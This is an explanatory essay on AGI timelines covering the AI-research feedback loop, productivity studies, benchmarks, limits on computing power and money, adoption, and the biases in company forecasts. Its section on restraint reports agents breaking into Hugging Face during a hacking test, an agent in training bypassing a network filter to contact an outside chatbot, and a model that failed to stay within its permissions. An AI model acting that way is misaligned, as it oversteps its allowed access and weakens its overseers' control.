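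Taken literally, the formula makes S infinite within a few years whenever λ is comfortably above β. The philosopher Toby Ord disputes this in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), where he shows that growth can't reach infinity at a finite date unless the time each trip round the loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. Training a leading model can take three months or more. If it always took that long, progress could still be faster than exponential, but each new generation would have to wait for its training run.

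Progress accelerates only if the ratio λ/β is greater than 1. The main estimates come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that at those values, with no other bottlenecks, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation.

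### What slows the loop

Full automation matters in that calculation because the work AI can't do soon dominates. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes

1 / [(1 − p) + p / s]

times as fast. A tenfold speed-up on half the work gives 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or 1.8 times overall. On 90% of the work, it gives 5.3 times. Even instant completion of half the work would only double the overall speed.

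Anthropic has already encountered this rule, known as Amdahl's law. Once Claude was writing most of the company's code, human review became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The rule may also explain the gap METR found at Anthropic between the 12-fold productivity gain that staff reported and the 1.9-fold speed-up in benchmark scores. A 12-fold speed-up on 52% of the work, with the rest unchanged, would produce a 1.9-fold speed-up overall.

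Computing power for experiments is a harder bottleneck to remove. Researchers test ideas by training models with them, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its 2024 research computing power on final training runs. Most of the rest went to experiments. Millions of AI systems doing research on the same chips could spend much of their time waiting for results.

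Suppose labour, human or artificial, contributes a share a of research input and experiments contribute the rest. If better software provides more labour but no more experiments, R rises only as S^a, and the exponent falls from λ − β to aλ − β. Progress then accelerates only if a is greater than β/λ. With Ho and Whitfill's values, labour's share would have to exceed 53% at the high end of their range and 83% at the low end. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour's share is that low, progress would slow across the whole range.

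That may be too pessimistic. Better software also reduces the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, so the same chips could run more experiments of the same kind. Better AI researchers might learn more from each experiment. Chan and colleagues conclude that the loop probably can't sustain itself if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they have to. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests, yet some ideas that work in small models fail in big ones.

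### How much research AI already does

Anthropic has published striking evidence that the feedback loop between AI and AI research is getting stronger. It reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude "leads" work when it does it with only high-level human supervision.

Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the index depends on their judgement as well as on the company's definitions. The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't show how much faster research is moving. If Claude leads the quarter that was easiest to hand over, or does extra work that nobody would otherwise have done, overall progress may have sped up by much less than a quarter. But a rise of that size in six months is hard to explain by rating errors alone.

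OpenAI's researchers are also using far more AI. A company chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's use of coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. The chart measures cost, though, and a researcher can spend a lot on experiments that fail.

Results from performance tests are more mixed. Anthropic compared Claude's choices with those its human researchers had made at decision points in real projects. Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. They also report that, in companies' own tests, models usually did better on optimisation problems than people who had eight to 40 hours to work on them, but failed most of the complex debugging problems.

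Making training code run faster is one of the tasks where AI should do best, because a computer can time the result. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Its contributors had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1% took a person about 16 hours. The Decoder reports that METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026, and that they made only small contributions. But the company Prime Intellect reported that its agents had beaten its human baseline in a large automated search on the same contest.

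*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that can pick only the low-hanging apples. The robot quickly picks many apples from an untouched tree, but adds little once people have picked the lower branches. If AI research is like this, a new model will produce a burst of improvements, and progress will then slow until a more capable model can make the harder ones.

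The technology writer Ramez Naam doubts that using AI to speed up AI research has had much effect so far. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, even as its models' benchmark scores rose. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 Astra still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. Flat results on a small set of hard tasks don't rule out large gains elsewhere, but they are a reason not to treat the index or the spending figures as measures of progress.

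### Can agents do a whole research project?

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on complete research projects instead of tasks with a score to improve. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate credits for renting chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for the conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, one agent's paper scored 2 and the other scored 1, both clear rejections.

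The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines. Nine of the 11 colleagues who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to hit errors they couldn't resolve.

Their research judgement was much worse. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. AI reviewers, including the agents' own, pointed out many of the flaws the human experts later criticised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their claims, although they needed to rethink the research.

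In a second test on one of the questions, GPT-5.6 Sol repeated nearly all of these failures. But the sample is only two papers, and the graders knew an AI had written them. Stronger models have also come out since, and in September OpenAI said it had built a research intern. Kirgis and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about what their results mean for the loop, because nobody outside the companies knows how much of frontier AI development needs open-ended research. If most progress comes from improving measurable scores, agents with poor judgement could still speed it up a great deal.

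### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues try to answer this with a single threshold. They assume that algorithms and research input have each been growing about threefold a year, which implies a λ/β of about 1. They also estimate that each 1% improvement in algorithms raises the capability score on Epoch AI's index by about 0.065 points. The loop sustains itself only if that rise increases research input by at least another 1%, so a full point has to increase it by at least about 15% (1 / 0.065).

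They then estimate how much each point has actually raised productivity. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in early 2025, the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by spring 2026 Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). The feedback loops were therefore "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though the team thinks they are getting stronger.

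This conclusion reverses if λ/β is 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, because the threshold then falls from 15% to 8%, below the 9% gain. But 9% is probably too high. It comes from staff's own estimates, which Cunningham and colleagues think are very likely exaggerated. It also depends on counting a fourfold gain in labour as a fourfold gain in all research input. If labour is a third of the input, the gain is only about 3% per point. In a separate note that METR published in July, two members of the team call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

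The 12-fold figure that METR heard in October doesn't settle the matter either. Measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it would amount to at least 15% per point only if Anthropic's best internal model was no more than about 18 points ahead, and by then it was probably further ahead than that. But the most recent points may matter more than the average. A rise from four-fold to 12-fold in half a year is more than 15% per point if models gained fewer than eight points in that time. They would have gained seven at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured, or 13 at 1.9 times that rate.

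Anthropic's own test for dramatic acceleration is a sustained doubling of its overall pace, which it had not yet found by its October filing. Even a clear doubling wouldn't show that the loop can sustain itself, because companies were adding chips, staff and money at the same time. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share can grow so much only once or twice before the agents use all of a company's chips. A speed-up that depends on such growth will fade when the growth stops, but if λ is greater than β, progress would keep accelerating without it.

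Better data could narrow the range considerably. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. They also suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, to measure directly how well one can replace the other.

### The September 2026 paper

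Chan and colleagues' paper deserves attention partly because its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, along with OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less, which requires only a large speed-up, not Ord's infinite growth.

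According to one paper, AI is on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI research and development within a few years. Once AI systems match expert researchers at about today's running costs, a single leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. The paper also mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

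The paper is more cautious about whether an explosion would follow. It considers four kinds of friction: diminishing returns, limited computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take time, such as long training runs. According to the paper, diminishing returns probably wouldn't prevent an explosion, but the evidence on computing power is mixed. It projects that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. Coding agents can get around this by testing their own work, but biology may still need slow experiments. The paper has no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress.

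They conclude that the productivity gains have "not yet reached the threshold", and add that newer systems are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for the claim, so this isn't independent confirmation. Some of the authors work for companies that benefit from the idea that their products will soon transform the world. Hinton and Bengio don't, and the paper recommends that governments make companies disclose more and develop ways to constrain them. It makes a good case for preparing for an explosion, which is worth doing even if the odds are modest, but it gives no probability that one will happen.

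### Why this divides short timelines from long ones

People who agree on every benchmark score and on how much progress AGI still needs can give dates decades apart because they disagree about this feedback loop. LEAP's median expert date of 2050 was about 23.5 years away in December 2026. If the experts assumed the old pace of progress, and everything needed for AGI now came 1.9 times as fast, the date would move to about 2039. Reaching AGI by the end of 2029 would require progress to average nearly eight times the old pace. Buying chips faster is unlikely to achieve that, so someone who expects AGI by 2029 must believe in strong feedback or think that AGI needs much less progress than LEAP's experts do.

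Forecasters have generally thought strong feedback unlikely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 pilot study by METR in which the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Accepting Clark's estimate of a roughly 60% chance that an AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028 would make a tripling seem much more plausible.

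Benchmarks can't settle this disagreement because they measure what a model can do, not how much sooner the next model will arrive as a result. Someone who thinks λ is below β could see AI pass every coding test and still expect progress to slow once spending levels off.

Strong feedback might also speed up the wrong abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. AI could therefore keep improving at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but improve much more slowly in its judgement or its ability to learn on the job. Tom Reed goes further in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), arguing that even fully automated AI research isn't sufficient for superintelligence.

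However, a narrow system's discoveries can also help make AI more general. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a narrow system that, while optimizing for benchmark scores, finds an algorithm that lets models learn from very few examples and keep learning after release. An AI company with that algorithm would have solved one of the main problems Hassabis still listed in April. Without a discovery like that, an explosion in AI research could leave AGI, by his definition, years away.

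## Why might the path to AGI be longer than the trends suggest?

AGI or its effects could arrive later than recent trends suggest for four reasons. Test scores may exaggerate how much real work AI can do. Today's systems may lack abilities that more of the same training won't give them. Computing power, money and data may grow more slowly than they have recently. People may also adopt AI slowly or deliberately hold it back.

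A missing ability or a shortage of chips would delay AGI itself, while slow adoption would mostly delay its effects on the economy. A pause could delay either, depending on whether a company stops training a model or only declines to release it. The gap between AI's performance on tests and its performance at work is harder to classify, because AI may be unable to do part of a job, or people may not yet have reorganised the job around it.

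### Test scores and real work

METR, whose time-horizon estimates underlie many short timelines, also ran the best-known experiment suggesting that test scores exaggerate AI's usefulness. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 experienced programmers to list real tasks on open-source software they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each of the 246 tasks, which took about two hours apiece. When allowed AI, most chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

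Programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts predicted 38%. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown may have been tiny, but the forecasts were badly wrong.

The trial was small, and the setting was hard for AI. The software averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards, and the programmers knew it very well. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, many of them specific to this setting. They say the result doesn't show that AI is useless elsewhere or that later models would fail to speed up the same programmers.

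METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten programmers who returned from the original trial and 4% less for the 47 new ones. Neither result was clearly different from zero.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One programmer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

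Leaving out a few such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a programmer has nine two-hour tasks, which AI shortens by 5% each, and one 20-hour task, which AI shortens to two hours. AI cuts her total time by about half, but if she keeps the long task out of the experiment, the measured saving is only 5%.

The finding that people misjudge AI's effect on their own speed may stay relevant longer than the 19% figure, because much of the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from staff estimates. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. Respondents also thought it increased the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group.

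Company records avoid this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief asked staff in June 2025 to double their output within a year. The chief measured output in *pull requests*, batches of changed code that programmers submit for review. The company didn't limit its staff's use of AI, and output per active programmer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

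AI probably caused only part of that increase. He et al. compared each programmer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is a gain of 46%. Two alternative methods gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, but He et al. think those methods understate a benefit that grows with use. They regard the company as close to a best case.

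The gain was also concentrated in newer code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects begun since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. That fits METR's first trial, where the average project was about eight and a half years old. Someone who tries AI on a new project may therefore overestimate how much it would help with the old software that many companies depend on.

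Because programmers wrote code faster, each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Programmers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, so quality apparently didn't collapse, but that measure wouldn't capture code that works today and is hard to maintain.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the effect through to finished software. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, matching each one who adopted AI with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effects of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

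| Measure of output | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with an economic model in which each stage combines AI's output with human effort. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If X is the output of the previous stage, H is human effort, both start at 1 and they have equal weight, then

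output = [½ X⁻³ + ½ H⁻³]^(−1/3)

Doubling X raises output by 21%, and even infinite X raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are only an illustration, but the calculation shows why a huge increase in code can produce so few extra releases.

More app releases may not mean more use either. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four large marketplaces but no increase in total usage during the apps' first three months. Quartz (2026) points out that code may ship weeks or months after someone writes it, and that the data leaves out companies' internal software. Some of the missing output could therefore appear later, or already exist inside companies where outsiders can't count it.

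These studies show that AI couldn't replace whole software teams in early 2026. But they all measure people working with AI, so they can't show when AI will be able to work without people. Human review is a bottleneck only while people have to do it. An AI that could decide what to build, check the result and take responsibility for mistakes would remove that bottleneck, and output could then rise very quickly.

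Tests that require AI to finish a whole job alone give more direct evidence about what it still lacks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab, contains 108 computer jobs, such as submitting an expense claim. The median job takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In June, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, finished 20.6% of them, although an older Claude model already had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks. The agents rarely had trouble operating a program, but they forgot instructions, missed emails that arrived during the job, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check their work.

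Scores have since risen. On the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard from Snorkel AI, one of the project's partners, two runs of Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort finished 44.33% and 31.43% of the jobs. Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark results, warns that August changes to the tasks and grading make runs hard to compare. Snorkel AI says that even the best agents finish almost none of the longest jobs.

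The 72.6% that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives for that model isn't comparable with these figures. According to Steel.dev, it is a partial score on a subset of the tasks, and an agent can earn partial credit without finishing a task. In its better run, Opus 5 had a partial score of 77.67%, so it earned about 60% of the credit on jobs it failed to finish, although unfinished work such as an incomplete expense claim is of little use to an employer.

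Low scores on a new benchmark are weak evidence for a long path, because people build new benchmarks when models have nearly mastered the old ones. Uneven scores across benchmarks are more informative. On Snorkel AI's leaderboards, Astra scores 68.1% on Terminal-Bench-Science, which uses tasks from scientists' own work. On MBABench 2.0, which tests whether AI can build financial models in spreadsheets, it scores only 15.8%, the highest score of any model. If AGI means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work, it won't arrive until AI can do both kinds of task well.

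### Abilities that may be missing

Dwarkesh Patel thinks the biggest ability AI lacks is learning on the job. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he argues that employees are valuable mainly because they build up context, learn from their failures and keep making small improvements. A language model doesn't learn this way as people use it. He compares working with one to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and writing notes for the next student. However good the notes are, someone who has never played can't play well from reading them. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn white-collar work on the job as easily as a person by 2032.

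Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, makes a similar case in Patel's interview *AGI is still a decade away*. He says agents can't remember what people teach them and aren't good enough at using computers. He learned from self-driving cars that each extra "nine" of reliability, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the one before.

Some of his doubts didn't last long. According to the blog post *AI Made Developers Slower Then December Happened* (2026), he called the hype about coding agents "exaggerated" in October 2025, but by late January 2026 he was writing about a phase shift in their abilities. He could change his mind about coding agents and still expect AGI to take a decade, because better coding agents don't provide lasting memory.

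Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (quoted in Alliancy, *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, 2026). He often points out that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the child's eyes send the brain about two megabytes a second, that comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much data as the text used to train a large language model. LeCun thinks text alone can't teach what the child learns about how objects move and break, so he wants AI to learn a model of the world from video and other sensory data.

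LeCun's comparison is a good argument about robots but a weaker one about office work, because a system might write contracts well without knowing how to stack plates. Leading models also train on images now, not just text. His objection therefore matters most for definitions of AGI that include physical skill, such as the one Hassabis used in January.

Gary Marcus expects neural networks to keep failing on problems that differ too much from their training data, and he wants to combine them with explicit, rule-based reasoning. These critics disagree about which ability matters most, which suggests that nobody has a reliable theory of what AGI requires. But if AGI requires every human cognitive ability, a single missing one is enough to delay it, so only one of the critics has to be right.

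In a survey of researchers for the *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, 76% of 475 respondents said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question wasn't about dates, so someone could give that answer and still expect a new approach to succeed in five years. The meaning of "current approaches" is also unclear. Companies have greatly expanded reinforcement learning since the survey, and respondents might disagree about whether that counts as scaling or a new approach.

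AI has also passed supposed limits very quickly. When Epoch AI introduced Tier 4, the hardest set of FrontierMath problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected set in September 2026. Well before then, there was enough evidence to reject the view that language models could only repeat familiar mathematics.

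ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to measuring the abilities that Patel and Karpathy describe. It puts an AI in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the environments. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the highest score by a leading model was 0.5% at the launch in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and Astra scored 62.7% in September.

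Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with different software around the model, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view as it works. The 62.7% is the fairer number for comparisons because it comes from the foundation's standard set-up, which treats every company's model alike. The 37-point gap suggests that good software can make up for some weaknesses in a model's memory. It doesn't show that the model can learn a job over six months, because short games can't test that.

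Memory may matter less than Patel suggests if companies can get most of its benefit from notes, search and frequent retraining. But those substitutes may work for a week and then break down as the notes pile up. Patel expects a sudden jump once someone solves the memory problem, because many copies of one model could do different jobs and share what they learn. If one discovery could bring AGI much closer, uncertainty about when that discovery will come should widen a forecast in both directions, not simply move it later.

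AI may also still lack the ability to come up with original ideas. Its recent proofs of famous mathematical results are strong evidence that it can discover something new, but people had already posed those questions and knew what would count as an answer. Choosing a question worth years of work is a different skill, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did badly at a small version of it.

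Benchmarks alone are unlikely to settle whether these gaps matter. Sarma and colleagues suggest two better signs that people with long timelines should reconsider: AI completing several-week software projects without help, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. By Anthropic's own count, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August, so the second could happen soon, although outsiders would have trouble confirming it.

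### Computing power, electricity and money

AI companies have improved their models partly by using far more computing power each year, which they can't keep doing forever. If they haven't reached AGI when growth in computing power slows, getting there could take much longer than the trends suggest.

Toby Ord doubts that extra computing power buys as much as people think. He told 80,000 Hours that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much computing power. If error falls as a power of computing power C, this means

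error ∝ C^(−0.05)

so ten times as much computing power removes only about 11% of the error. However, the error here is in predicting text, and small improvements in prediction have gone along with large improvements in what models can do. The formula shows that progress is expensive, but it doesn't say how much error a system can have and still be AGI.

In February 2026, Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026" in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*. He thought companies could increase the computing power for reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matched the amount used for *pretraining*, the initial training on huge amounts of text. They could then afford roughly another tenfold increase, after which no cheap gains would remain. He also noted that reinforcement learning improves only some abilities, mainly those where a computer can check the answer.

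Ord also expected "a bit of slowdown" in 2026, and that looks wrong so far. METR found faster progress at Anthropic, and Epoch AI's index kept rising at about its recent pace. Ord's main prediction hasn't been tested yet.

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examined how much scaling is physically possible, given limits on electricity, chip manufacturing and training data, and the delays inside very large training runs. It concluded that companies could probably train a model using about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed. Electricity and chips were the tightest limits. This is consistent with Ord, because a company could build a bigger model and still get a disappointing return from it.

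Supplying enough electricity to train larger models will require a lot of construction. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest working AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. That is less than a fifth of the five gigawatts that Anthropic said training a single leading model would need by 2027. Linking several sites helps, but each site still needs power plants, grid connections and permits that take years to arrange.

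Money may run short before electricity does. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. If that growth continued, the four companies would invest about $7 trillion in 2030, which is more than a fifth of the American economy today. Investors might fund one or two more years of such growth, and perhaps more if revenue keeps tripling, but they are unlikely to fund four without AGI or something close to it.

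The essay *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that computing power for training will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. At that pace, it would take 20 to 25 years to repeat the roughly six years of growth that began with ChatGPT. Chan and colleagues project a shortage of training text at about the time this slowdown would begin. The essay adds that current methods of teaching models to reason may mostly bring out abilities that pretraining already gave them. If so, companies couldn't rely on those methods once pretraining slowed.

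*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a more optimistic post, estimates that better algorithms make computing power go about three times as far each year, while hardware improves 1.4-fold. Together, these gains would multiply effective compute by about 4.2 a year even if AI's share of the economy stopped growing.

A simple calculation helps compare the two posts. Suppose training computing power now grows fourfold a year, with 1.4-fold growth coming from better hardware and the rest from higher spending. The table shows how long a tenfold increase in computing power would take before and after spending levels off.

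| What grows | While spending rises | After spending levels off | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power alone | 1.7 years | 6.8 years | 4.1 times |
| Computing power and algorithms | 0.9 years | 1.6 years | 1.7 times |

If AGI needs five more years of progress at today's pace, it would arrive at the end of 2031. But if spending levels off at the end of 2028, it would arrive in early 2034 with the smaller slowdown and in 2041 with the larger one. The actual date would probably fall between those two, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, so algorithms would improve more slowly too.

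AI that does AI research could make up for the lost growth if the feedback loop is strong enough. Otherwise, the chance of AGI arriving in any given year falls once growth slows, which is one reason Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecast ranges extend so late. If AGI hasn't arrived by about 2030, forecasters should therefore move their dates later by more than the time that has passed.

### Adoption and restraint

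In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people, companies and laws change slowly, especially where mistakes can kill someone. A hospital, for example, needs more evidence than a good test score before it changes its procedures to use a new model.

Most of their argument concerns AI's effects, but slow adoption can also delay improvements in AI's capabilities. In many jobs, AI has to learn from real use because no test reproduces everything that can go wrong. Makers of self-driving cars, for example, could collect experience on real roads only as fast as regulators and passengers allowed. AI avoids this delay in mathematics and much of programming, where it can practise on a computer.

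US Census Bureau figures show AI adoption rising steadily rather than suddenly. The share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, measured with the same survey question, according to figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. At that rate, half of firms would use AI around 2031. This measure gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank, so it understates the share of workers whose employers use AI. It also doesn't measure how much each firm uses AI, so a firm that drafts one email with a chatbot may count the same as one that has handed over half its work.

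Past adoption may be a poor guide to AGI, since companies have to do a lot of work to fit today's AI in. An AI that could do a remote employee's whole job could use the same email, documents and meetings as the person it replaced, so the company wouldn't have to redesign much. Narayanan and Kapoor could still reply that somebody has to be liable when the AI makes a mistake. Faster adoption seems likely for work such as customer support, but much less certain for medicine or law.

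Companies can also delay AI development on purpose, and OpenAI did so several times in 2026. In July, during a test of hacking ability, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to deploy, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

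A longer-lasting restriction followed in September, after an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot on the 20th. OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models wherever tools were involved, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It promised to resume training only when confident that it had extra safeguards.

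OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within its permissions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Shelving a finished model delays its effects but not the capability, since the model already exists. Pausing training does delay the capability, but a two-week pause by itself moves an AGI date by about two weeks at most.

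One company's pause delays the first AGI only if its rivals are behind or stop too. OpenAI's September incident did not stop Anthropic from releasing Claude Opus 5.5 two days later. Pauses could delay AGI by years if governments enforced them on every company, or if each more capable model caused worse incidents than the last. But a company that learned to control its agents during a pause could recover some of the lost time, because it could safely give them more of its research to do.

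Many forecasts leave out the possibility that people will deliberately slow AI development. Extending METR's trend assumes that companies keep training as fast as they can, AI Impacts asked researchers to imagine science continuing without major disruption, and Lifland and colleagues' 2027 forecast applies only if nobody deliberately slows progress. These are reasonable ways to estimate how soon AGI could be built, but forecasting when it *will* be built also requires estimating how likely a serious slowdown is and how long it would last. Someone who expects AGI in 2029 at full speed, but sees a 30% chance of a three-year pause before then, should give at least a 30% chance to AGI arriving in 2032 or later.

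## How much weight should a company's stated timeline carry?

A company leader's predicted date for AGI usually deserves a little weight. Leaders know things that outsiders don't, but most of them would probably predict early AGI whether or not it was coming. Someone who gave AGI a 10% chance by the end of 2028, and then heard a leader predict it by that date, might reasonably raise that to about 14%.

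### What leaders know

AI company leaders see the next generation of systems before anyone else, which 80,000 Hours considers their main advantage as forecasters. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Astra and then shelved its release, so its staff know what the model can do and the public doesn't. But this head start is probably only months long. It should help a lot in predicting the first half of 2027 but much less in predicting 2029, which depends on models nobody has trained yet.

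Leaders also decide how much to spend. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, up to $120.5 billion for computing power under contracts that run into 2029. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, the bill will be about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Anthropic's leaders could therefore predict their computing power for 2027 well before outsiders could, though they still had to guess what it would produce.

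Anthropic can see its own development from the inside, but it admits that it hasn't always noticed immediately when that development sped up, and that it might miss this again, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. Industry staff on LEAP's panel also gave forecasts much like those of other experts, so working at an AI company doesn't seem to change people's forecasts much.

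### What biases their dates

Early dates help companies raise money, because investors will pay more for a company that might build AGI by 2028 than for one with a slightly better chatbot. OpenAI was trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had found only $11 billion by early December, according to NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026), a Turkish round-up of American reports. The belief that a company might build AGI soon also attracts engineers who could work anywhere, and it gives governments a reason to consult the company about new rules.

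Company leaders could also be biased even if they sincerely believe their forecasts. Like AI safety leaders, they may have chosen this work because they already thought AGI was near. AI company founders who predicted the earliest dates probably also found it easiest to raise money. We should therefore expect the heads of today's leading companies to be optimistic about timelines.

Research on other founders and managers gives a rough idea of how large the bias could be. In *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988) asked 2,994 new American business owners to rate their own odds. About 81% put their chance of success at seven in ten or higher, and a third put it at ten in ten. Only about half of new American businesses last five years.

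Managers also give forecast ranges that are too narrow. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) asked American finance chiefs for ranges that had an 80% chance of containing the stock market's return. Only 36% of the ranges contained it. If the errors followed a bell curve, the ranges would have had to be about 2.7 times as wide to reach 80%.

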